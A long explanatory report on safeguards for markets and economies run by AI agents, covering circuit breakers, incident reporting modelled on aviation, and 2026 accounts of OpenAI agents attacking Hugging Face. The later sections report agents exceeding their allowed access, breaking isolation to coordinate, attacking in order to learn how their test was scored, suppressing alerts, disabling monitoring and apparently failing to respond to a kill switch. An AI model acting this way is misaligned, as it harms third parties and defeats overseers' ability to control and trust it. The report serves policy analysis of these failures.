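The old market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger during the crash on 6 May. Level 1 then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 companies, and the main indices were down about 9% at their lowest. The current thresholds replaced the old ones of 10%, 20% and 30% in April 2013, according to the SEC. A 7% threshold would probably have halted trading during the crash.

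The exchanges first used a simpler rule for single shares. From June 2010, they paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. This rule could stop trading only after somebody had already traded at a bad price. The bands, which the SEC approved as a pilot in May 2012, block such trades before they happen.

The bands faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent US shares down at the opening. *Equity Market Volatility*, a study of that morning by SEC staff, counted 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are funds that trade like shares and hold a basket of other securities. The affected products averaged more than three halts each, which means many halted again after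 reopening. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, counted pauses in 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds, or about one in five.

Normally, when a fund's shares cost $80 and the securities behind them are worth $100, traders buy the fund and sell the securities until the gap closes. That morning, nearly half of the securities that such funds held did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of safeguards meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off. Traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth, so they had little reason to buy it, and its price fell until a second safeguard, a price band, stopped trading. The delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung sharply even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to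 harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges made matters worse by responding in different ways.

The repairs took several years. Amendments 12 and 13 to the price-band rules took effect on 20 November 2017, together with new reopening procedures (SEC (2018)). Previously, trading could restart before a share had a new band, and waiting orders could trade at extreme prices. Markets Media's *SEC moves amend circuit breaker rules* explains that exchanges could now set temporary bands to cover that gap, which was expected to reduce repeat pauses.

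In April 2019, the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* made the bands permanent. Amendment 18 also stopped doubling their width during the first 15 minutes of trading, when the trouble of August 2015 began. Bands for the most heavily traded shares stayed double-width in the last 25 minutes of the day, according to Markets Media's *Short take limit up limit down for life*. The exchanges put the amendment into effect on 24 February 2020, four and a half years after the halts that exposed the problem.

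### Can a halt cause the panic it is meant to stop?

If traders expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the level that triggers the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect mathematically, comparing a market with a circuit breaker to the same market without one.

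In the model, investors can borrow to buy shares while the market is open, because they can sell quickly if prices fall, but they can't carry borrowed positions through a halt. An optimistic investor with $100,000 of savings and $100,000 of borrowed money therefore has to sell about half of the shares before trading stops. All such investors sell to more pessimistic ones, who will buy only at a lower price. Prices become much more volatile near the trigger, which makes a halt more likely. MIT Sloan's account of the model notes that the circuit breaker also tends to lower share prices overall.

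Chen and colleagues also found support for these predictions in market data. But an earlier version of their abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) quotes, says that the effect of breakers on investors' welfare depends on why they trade. A halt hurts people who are trading to reduce their risks and can help when most trading is irrational speculation, but while prices are falling, a regulator rarely knows why people are trading.

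China briefly used market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016. A 5% fall in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January. On 7 January, trading resumed at 9:57 after the first halt, and the index reached the second threshold three minutes later. The authorities dropped the breakers the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of those two days, found that the breakers failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

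The narrow gap between China's two thresholds probably made things worse. After the first halt, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would leave them unable to sell until the next day. In the US, the market has to fall another 13 points after the first halt before it closes for the day.

The US breakers operated four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | When the S&P 500 was down 7% | Fall by the close |
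|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the open | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The index never reached the second threshold, and all its shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, according to a New York Stock Exchange filing (SEC, 2021). The group was partly judging its own members' system, and it couldn't observe what would have happened without the halts. On three of the four days, the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped, so the halts didn't end the selling. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, has asked whether trading needed to pause so often when the market was reacting to a real shock.

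*The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined nine circuit-breaker events in six countries that month. In most of them, trading volume fell and the market became more stable, the opposite of a rush to trade. Taken with China's experience, this suggests that the magnet effect is real but depends on how close the next threshold is and how long traders expect a halt to last.

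AI agents could make the effect stronger. The thresholds are public, so an agent that must sell $1 million of shares by the end of the day can calculate how close a halt is and sell everything within a second. Exchanges could reduce this risk by halting trading when prices become too volatile instead of when they reach a known level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that this would reduce the side effects.

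### Proposals for markets full of agents

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden raised the idea of a circuit breaker for AI, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England hasn't decided to build one. She said Project Logos, the Bank's simulation work with other central banks, could explore whether such a safeguard is needed, whether markets that use agents are resilient enough, and whether agents' goals could include public policy aims. She didn't say what would trigger a stop, who would order it or which agents it would cover.

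In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a more detailed design. They consider an economy in which many AI agents trade services and may together become as capable as a single very advanced AI. Their circuit breakers respond to the agents' behaviour as well as to volatility. Possible triggers include a surge in transactions between agents, a group of agents taking over an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast.

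The response grows with the danger. In a market where agents normally exchange a million messages an hour, it might work like this (the figures are invented):

| Messages per hour | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| 3 million | Limit the fastest agents to 10 messages a second |
| 5 million | Also charge agents in the busiest part of the market 1 cent a message |
| 10 million | Pause all non-essential activity and alert human analysts |

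A charge of one cent per message slows heavy users without stopping ordinary ones. A shopping agent that asks five shops for a price pays five cents, while an agent that sends 100,000 messages pays $1,000. But market makers also send many messages to keep their prices current. If the charge drove them away during a sell-off, it could remove the remaining buyers, as the firms' automatic stops did in 2010. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that small taxes on agents' interactions carry risks.

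Restarting would be harder than under the US rules, where trading resumes after 15 minutes even if no one understands why prices fell. Tomašev and colleagues would allow full activity to resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a stock market can't close for a week each time agents do something puzzling. The design is also for a controlled environment separate from real financial systems, so an exchange would need to adapt it substantially before using it.

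Reid and colleagues list a different control, a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. Suppose 100,000 households have agents that look for the cheapest electricity. One supplier, with enough energy for 20,000 new customers, cuts its price, and all 100,000 agents switch to it overnight. The supplier has to raise its price again, and the agents all leave for the next one. If each switch took effect only after a delay, the supplier would have time to withdraw the offer.

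The delay would have to vary between agents, though. If every agent waits exactly ten days, all 100,000 still switch together, and they act on an old price. If the delays are spread evenly over ten days, about 10,000 switch each day and the supplier can close the offer after two days. Each agent should also check the price again before it switches. Reid and colleagues present delays as an option and make no policy recommendations.

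### What a market-wide stop can't easily do

A price trigger acts only after people have lost money. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 has lost $7,000 by the time the first halt begins. Lower thresholds would stop trading sooner but also stop it on more days when losses are ordinary. There is no index to trigger a halt when thousands of companies' agents all delay their payments, or when shopping agents all prefer the fastest seller.

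Triggers based on behaviour could act earlier, but they need information that regulators don't routinely receive. If 50 firms start selling the same share, an exchange can see their orders, but not that 40 of the firms use agents built on the same model, or that all 40 agents have just read the same false headline. To tell a shared fault from a sensible reaction to bad news, a regulator would need to know within seconds which model each agent at every firm runs on and what information it acted on. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring organisations to share their monitoring of agents with whoever runs the common market. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that no single party can put in place the measures needed against failures that compound across many agents.

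Keeping behaviour triggers secret might stop agents from staying just below them, and Reid and colleagues recommend secrecy for breakers that protect shared resources. In a share market, secrecy could also weaken the magnet effect, but traders who can't tell when the next halt will come may sell earlier.

Trading can also move to wherever the halt doesn't apply. In March 2020, CME staff halted share-index futures and options by hand about a minute after each market-wide halt began, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the gaps. That is a small number, but an agent connected to several markets could switch between them in well under a second, leaving it plenty of time to trade in a one-minute gap. US exchanges have proposed temporary price bands for overnight trading while they gather data for permanent ones. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on exchanges in many countries, with no shared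 circuit breaker. To stop agents everywhere at once, regulators in those countries would have to agree on a trigger in advance and trust one another's data when the trigger was reached.

Finally, a halt can stop people from raising cash they need. Suppose a company has to pay its broker $2 million by noon to cover losses on futures, and planned to raise the money by selling shares. If share trading stops, the company has to sell something else, such as bonds, and the selling spreads to another market. A fifteen-minute halt will rarely matter this much, but one that lasts until someone has explained the agents' behaviour could.

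If a halt covered only AI agents, other traders could keep selling while the agents' customers watched the price fall. A regulator could let those customers trade by hand during the halt, but their brokers would need enough working systems and staff to handle a rush of orders.

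## Reporting incidents and learning from them

A circuit breaker can stop a sell-off without anyone knowing its cause. Preventing another sell-off is harder, because someone has to find the cause and warn every other firm that may have the same fault.

### From one firm's failure to everyone's repair

Suppose a broker's agent overpays for shares because a data supplier sent it an old price. Thirty other brokers buy data from the same supplier. Learning from the failure takes six steps:

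1. **Report.** The broker tells a regulator or a reporting body what happened, even if it doesn't yet know why.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** The broker keeps the agent's logs, memory and model version. The supplier keeps a copy of the prices it sent, which it might otherwise delete after a week.
3. **Investigate.** Someone who can see both sets of records works out the cause. With only its own logs, the broker might blame the model.
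4. **Classify.** The investigator records the case in standard terms, such as "old input, no age check", so that others can search for similar ones.
5. **Recommend.** The investigator advises all 31 brokers to reject prices more than two seconds old, and advises the supplier to put a time on every price.
6. **Check.** Six months later, someone finds out whether the brokers and the supplier have done this.

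The broker can repair its own agent after the third step, but the other thirty benefit only if somebody completes the remaining steps. None of them has lost money yet, so they can easily put off a recommendation if nobody checks whether they have followed it.

### How aviation divides the work

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

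The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to pass on warnings like that one. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report their own mistakes or anything else that seemed dangerous. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it, because pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA's analysts have received more than two million reports. They read the reports, alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database.

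People who report aviation incidents to NASA have two main protections. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it waives the fine or suspension as long as the violation was unintentional, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and they had no other violations in the past five years. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace therefore has a good reason to report it promptly.

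The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and is independent of the FAA. It can't write rules or fine an airline for causing a crash. Airlines must notify the Board immediately and preserve the wreckage, recordings and records. The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer help collect facts but have no say in what the Board names as the probable cause. People who sue for damages can't use the Board's report as evidence. When the Board makes a recommendation to the FAA, the government must answer within 90 days, and the Board publishes whether it finds the answer acceptable.

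NASA collects far more reports than the NTSB has accidents to investigate, but its analysts can't verify most of them. The NTSB does establish the facts in detail, though usually only after someone has been hurt or killed.

No body appears to have either role for AI agents. An employee who approved a fake invoice, but noticed just in time to recall the payment, could tell their employer, who can dismiss them, or a regulator, who can fine the employer, so many would probably keep quiet.

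### What the law requires now

Several reporting laws could apply when an agent fails. Regulation SCI is the SEC's rule on the computer systems of exchanges, and DORA is the EU's law on technology risk in finance. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models.

| Law | Who reports what | To whom | How fast | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
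| Regulation SCI | Exchanges, clearing houses and some other venues: system disruptions, intrusions and compliance failures | SEC | Immediately, and in writing within 24 hours | Since November 2015 |
| DORA | Banks, brokers, payment firms and other financial firms: major technology incidents | National financial regulator | Within 4 hours of classing it as major and 24 hours of noticing it; an update 72 hours later; a final report a month after that | Since 17 January 2025 |
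| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: serious incidents | National authority | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers: serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Since 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
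| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers: safety incidents | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The National Law Review reported that the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will now apply first to listed uses, such as credit scoring, and later to AI built into regulated products. Most trading and shopping agents are in neither group.

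A broker that repeated Knight Capital's error would have no duty to report it under Regulation SCI, which doesn't cover brokers. The exchanges wouldn't have to report it either if their own systems had worked normally. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

DORA covers brokers, but it defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems. An agent that makes bad purchases while every system runs normally may not qualify. The firm must also classify the incident as major, using several thresholds that include costs and losses above €100,000. The agent that overpays by $7,300 a year would fall far below that amount.

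SB 53 has an even higher threshold. Losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. So a developer whose agents attacked another company without hurting anyone could argue that it did not have to report the attack.

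None of these laws requires firms to report near misses in general. Regulation SCI comes closest, because it requires exchanges to send the SEC a quarterly summary of disruptions and intrusions that had little or no effect.

### Counting incidents from the news

Two public collections of AI incidents partly fill the gap. Partnership on AI launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, and the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a report of an AI system that caused or nearly caused harm, and editors group reports of the same event. Most of the reports are news articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incidents monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories from around the world. The monitor separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could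 have.

Both are useful for finding examples. An engineer building a payment agent can look up how others have gone wrong. But neither can show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how many actions agents took.

A rise in press reports of agent failures doesn't show that the failure rate has risen, because the number of actions and the share of failures reported can also change. Suppose the press reports 200 failures one year and 300 the next. If agents carried out one billion actions in the first year and the press reported a tenth of the failures, there were 2,000 failures, or two per million actions. If agents carried out three billion actions in the second year and the press reported a twentieth of the failures, there were 6,000, which is still two per million. Under different assumptions, the rate could have doubled or halved.

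The press also reports some failures more than others. Lobstar Wilde's gift to a stranger made headlines in several languages, while a company whose agent overpays suppliers may never notice the error. Airline accident figures are easier to compare because crashes are hard to hide and regulators know how many hours aircraft fly.

### Who could see the attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a hard case for incident reporting because the records were split between two companies. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) summarised California's account, in which about 700 agents carried out some 17,600 actions in two and a half days, an average of one every 12 seconds. Hugging Face's entire security team spent two weeks repairing the damage.

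| Who | What they could see | What they couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' messages, written reasoning and actions | Hugging Face's own records of the damage |
| Hugging Face | Unauthorised activity on its servers | Whose agents were responsible, and why they were doing it |
| Invited investigators | Records that OpenAI shared | Anything OpenAI had not recorded or did not share |
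| Other researchers | Traces that agents left on public websites | Everything else |

OpenAI was by far the best placed to see what its agents were doing, but it didn't monitor them closely enough. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were getting out.

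A legal deadline would have done little to speed up the disclosure. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and announced it the next day. If New York's law had been in force and had covered the attack, the company would have had until about 23 July to report it. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August. Both periods start only when the developer learns of an incident, and learning of this one was the slowest step for OpenAI.

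Outside investigators established much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour. METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling them, published findings on 26 August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how their test was scored. Hugging Face couldn't have worked that out from its own servers. But METR, unlike the NTSB, has no legal power to demand records, so such an investigation depends on the developer's cooperation.

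### Pauses, and another escape

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In a statement that month, quoted by the commentator thezvi, OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence throughout training that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as intended and respond to human oversight.

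On 20 September an agent in another training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* also mentioned that an agent had failed to respond to a kill switch. This would matter to anyone who relies on such a switch, but a passing remark in the trade press is thin evidence.

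The second pause shows that OpenAI was willing to act quickly on an incident, but also that whatever it changed in August had not stopped agents from getting out. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company decided both when to stop and when the safeguards were good enough. By contrast, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, the FAA grounded the model in the US in March 2019 and decided in November 2020 that it could fly again.

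The complaint also cites access to an Australian government portal in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) describes it as a health statistics portal. The portal covers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK) reports California's allegation that OpenAI's models reached data that was not public. OpenAI did not promptly tell Australia about the access.

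Evidence can be lost when an incident is reported late. If an agency deletes its access logs after 60 days and learns of an intrusion 90 days after it happened, it has to rely on the developer's account of what the agents accessed. An agent can also damage the developer's own records. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

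### OpenAI's framework for disclosure

By September, OpenAI faced complaints that it reported incidents late or not at all. Reuters had revealed that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company acknowledged another intrusion, into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had made it public.

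On 16 September the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** OpenAI aims to publish within 12 business days.
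- **Larger investigation:** for complex cases, especially those that involve other organisations. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* found no fixed deadline.

The framework covers more than the laws do. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, an incident does not have to cause harm, so near misses can qualify.

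OpenAI released six cases with the framework, the earliest from October 2025, eleven months before the release. In one, a model invented company earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. An investment firm whose research agent did the same could trade on invented figures. In another, agents told to use only local files put a workbook on a public website so that other agents could collect it. All six cases happened in training or testing. OpenAI warned that the list is incomplete and doesn't show how often its models misbehave.

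The most serious cases have the weakest deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the details of a weakness before the affected organisation has fixed it. But it can tell that organisation privately on the first day, and could easily commit to doing so within a deadline set in hours. The framework allows an early public notice while an investigation continues.

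| Task | US aviation | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports of near misses | NASA | OpenAI's safety and alignment teams |
| Investigate serious cases | NTSB | The same teams |
| Decide what to publish | NASA and NTSB | OpenAI; staff who disagree can appeal to senior leaders |
| Follow up on recommendations | NTSB | Apparently nobody outside OpenAI |

An employee who thinks the company is hiding something can therefore appeal only to people who run it. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the authorities about catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, but most of the six cases would be too small for this protection to apply.

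OpenAI calls the framework a first step and wants to work with other developers and regulators on more objective criteria. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reported that the company is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government. The article also said that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had disclosed incidents months after they happened, so OpenAI isn't the only developer that has been slow to report.

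### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. He sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, which would violate California's Unfair Competition Law, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

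The most important allegation for incident reporting is that OpenAI publicly disclosed fewer incidents than it admitted to the California attorney general's office. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. NPR also reported the discrepancy, but didn't give the figure of 27.

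If both numbers are right and count the same thing, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of its losses of control, and any failure rate estimated from its public reports would have been too low by a factor of at least three. But the counts may differ because OpenAI described several losses of control as one incident or left out trivial ones. Bonta has also called the losses of control "80 known incidents", which sounds like 80 attacks similar to the one on Hugging Face. International Business Times UK pointed out that they are losses of control reported by OpenAI, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

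OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, an independent report the company had commissioned, stronger safeguards and the September framework. According to Myrow, he denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the investigation, and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face one. The statements that NPR and the Associated Press quoted don't explain the gap between 80 and 27. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" and similar material, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

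The state is seeking civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The state has also asked for an order requiring OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

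A lawsuit can reveal facts that voluntary reports leave out. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before a trial could produce a fuller account of what happened, though a settlement could prevent this. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records on Hugging Face.

But lawsuits can discourage reporting. OpenAI gave California a number, which the state then used in a complaint against the company. Other developers' lawyers may now advise them to count less carefully. Aviation reduces this problem by keeping confidential reports away from the agency that punishes people and the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits. Neither protection would cover a company that deliberately misled the public, as California alleges OpenAI did.

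Little more happened in the following week. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta had repeated the accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, but mentioned no new step in court.

### Arizona's investigation

On 18 November Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". According to Reuters' *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*, she wouldn't name the other companies or the banks her office had contacted.

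Mayes didn't say what the agents had done, and Infobae found no report of affected customers. Outages at some US banks the week before had added to fears of an attack by agents, but no one had disclosed such an attack. Mayes may have meant customers' own agents logging in with shared passwords, which banks had complained about in October, or agents that broke in without anyone's permission. A break-in would be far more serious than the use of shared passwords, which would be mainly a dispute about authority.

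Federal regulators may already know more about incidents than the public does. Since 2022, US banks have had to notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of a computer security incident that seriously disrupts their business, or is likely to. The regulator keeps these notices confidential. If an agent only read some account balances, the bank would probably not have to notify its regulator.

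## Whether failures are found and fixed over time

An incident report prevents the next failure only if somebody acts on it. Optimists expect that people will. Agents will make mistakes, as early cars and steamboats did, and each mistake will lead to a repair that makes the next one less likely. This argument has five premises:

1. Failures are visible, so someone who can act on them notices.
2. Failures are survivable, so people are still able to make the repair.
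3. Failures are traceable, so engineers can find the fault and others can find out who is responsible.
4. Faults are repairable, so engineers can remove one without adding another that is just as bad.
5. Someone with the power to make the repair has a reason to do it.

All five conditions hold when an agent pays a supplier twice. The supplier's statement shows the extra payment, the company is short by the amount of one invoice, and the log shows a missed confirmation. A unique reference on each payment prevents a repeat, and the company saves money by adding one. People disagree about how many agent failures will be like this.

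### The case for trial and error

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic that failures will be found and fixed. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades. They think people will give an agent important work only after it has done less important work reliably. In one of their examples, a robot is sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owner would shut it down and redesign it.

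"AI as Normal Technology" expects markets to provide most of the motive for finding and fixing failures, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. For example, the self-driving car company Cruise was less cautious than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Regulators can step in where the market motive is too weak, as they did with new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010.

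Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how failures can go uncorrected or be corrected too late. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies raced to cut corners until regulation made them pay for the harm. Social media has been harder to correct, partly because few people can prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. A company whose agent controlled almost every consumer device could destroy a catastrophic amount of data before it went out of business. They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it, for example through early warning systems and incident reporting.

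*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, concedes that earlier transitions were not smooth. Teenagers once brought down leading shopping websites, for example. It also concedes that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires many public bodies to work together. The essay's optimism is therefore partly about what governments could do rather than what they are doing.

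Some organisation theorists are hopeful for a different reason. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described how young crews on US aircraft carriers land jets on a moving deck with few serious accidents. The high-reliability school, which grew out of this research, found similar habits in air traffic control and at a nuclear power station. These organisations keep spare people and equipment, train constantly and treat small errors as warnings, and on the carriers even a very junior sailor can stop a landing.

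A bank could copy this by letting any employee stop an agent without fear of punishment. But the school mostly studied organisations that already had good records, so it is less clear how one with a poor record can improve. Unlike a navy that cancels a landing, a broker that keeps stopping its agents may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

### Failures that stay hidden

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the first premise. He describes an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from sending the messages, and customers have as many problems as before. Wentworth thinks training AI on people's ratings has the same effect. It fixes some problems but also favours whatever mistakes the raters overlook. An invoice agent trained this way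 could learn to produce neat paperwork for the wrong payments.

Sometimes nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test of the engine couldn't reveal the lead's harm to people, because it took decades of large-scale use to appear.

Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which Wentworth quotes at length, adds a measurement problem. Trial and error is good at improving what people can measure quickly, such as reported crime or a customer's wealth on paper, but worse at preventing crime or giving the customer real control over resources. Christiano expects people to keep correcting the measures for a while, until the corrections become too complicated for them to work out. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. In the second half, he also disputes that failures will be survivable, because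 AI systems that seek influence could fail together on a scale from which people can't recover.

These arguments are weaker for a payment agent than for a financial adviser. If an agent empties an account, the bank balance shows it, even if the agent's report looks good. If an adviser puts a customer in a mediocre fund for 20 years, the customer may never find out what a better fund would have earned. Experiments can reveal some hidden failures. Anthropic, for example, sold the same belongings through a stronger and a weaker model and compared the prices.

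Wentworth's claim is also conditional. He argues that researchers should concentrate on cases where trial and error fails, because people will probably solve the others anyway. This doesn't show that cases where it fails are common. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) responds to him by asking whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does, but says that trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

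OpenAI's agents left signs of misbehaviour before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody acted on them. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, the company admitted that these signs "could have triggered an earlier response". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks how many similar events the public has never heard about. So the first premise can be false even when a developer's logs contain the evidence.

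### Accidents that nobody can trace in time

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, challenges the third and fourth premises. Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators can't understand in time. Tight coupling means that each event quickly triggers the next, so there is no time to step in.

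The trading halts of August 2015, in which one safeguard set off another, fit this description. Such failures are unsurprising under Perrow's theory, because each added safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. He thought society should redesign some technologies and abandon others.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) accepts that such accidents will happen but argues that they help people prepare. Its example is the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that got out of control in 1988 and infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. System administrators who happened to know one another contained it. Five weeks later the first computer emergency response team was announced, with four part-time workers. But similar teams elsewhere took years to set up, and the essay dates the end of that effort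 to 2005. It warns that there isn't that much time to prepare for malicious swarms of agents.

Another answer to Perrow is to loosen the coupling. In his scheme, a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely brings down another. A payment delay or a separate account with a small balance can similarly keep an agent's mistake from spreading. These measures slow the agent down, though, and speed is often why the principal wanted an agent.

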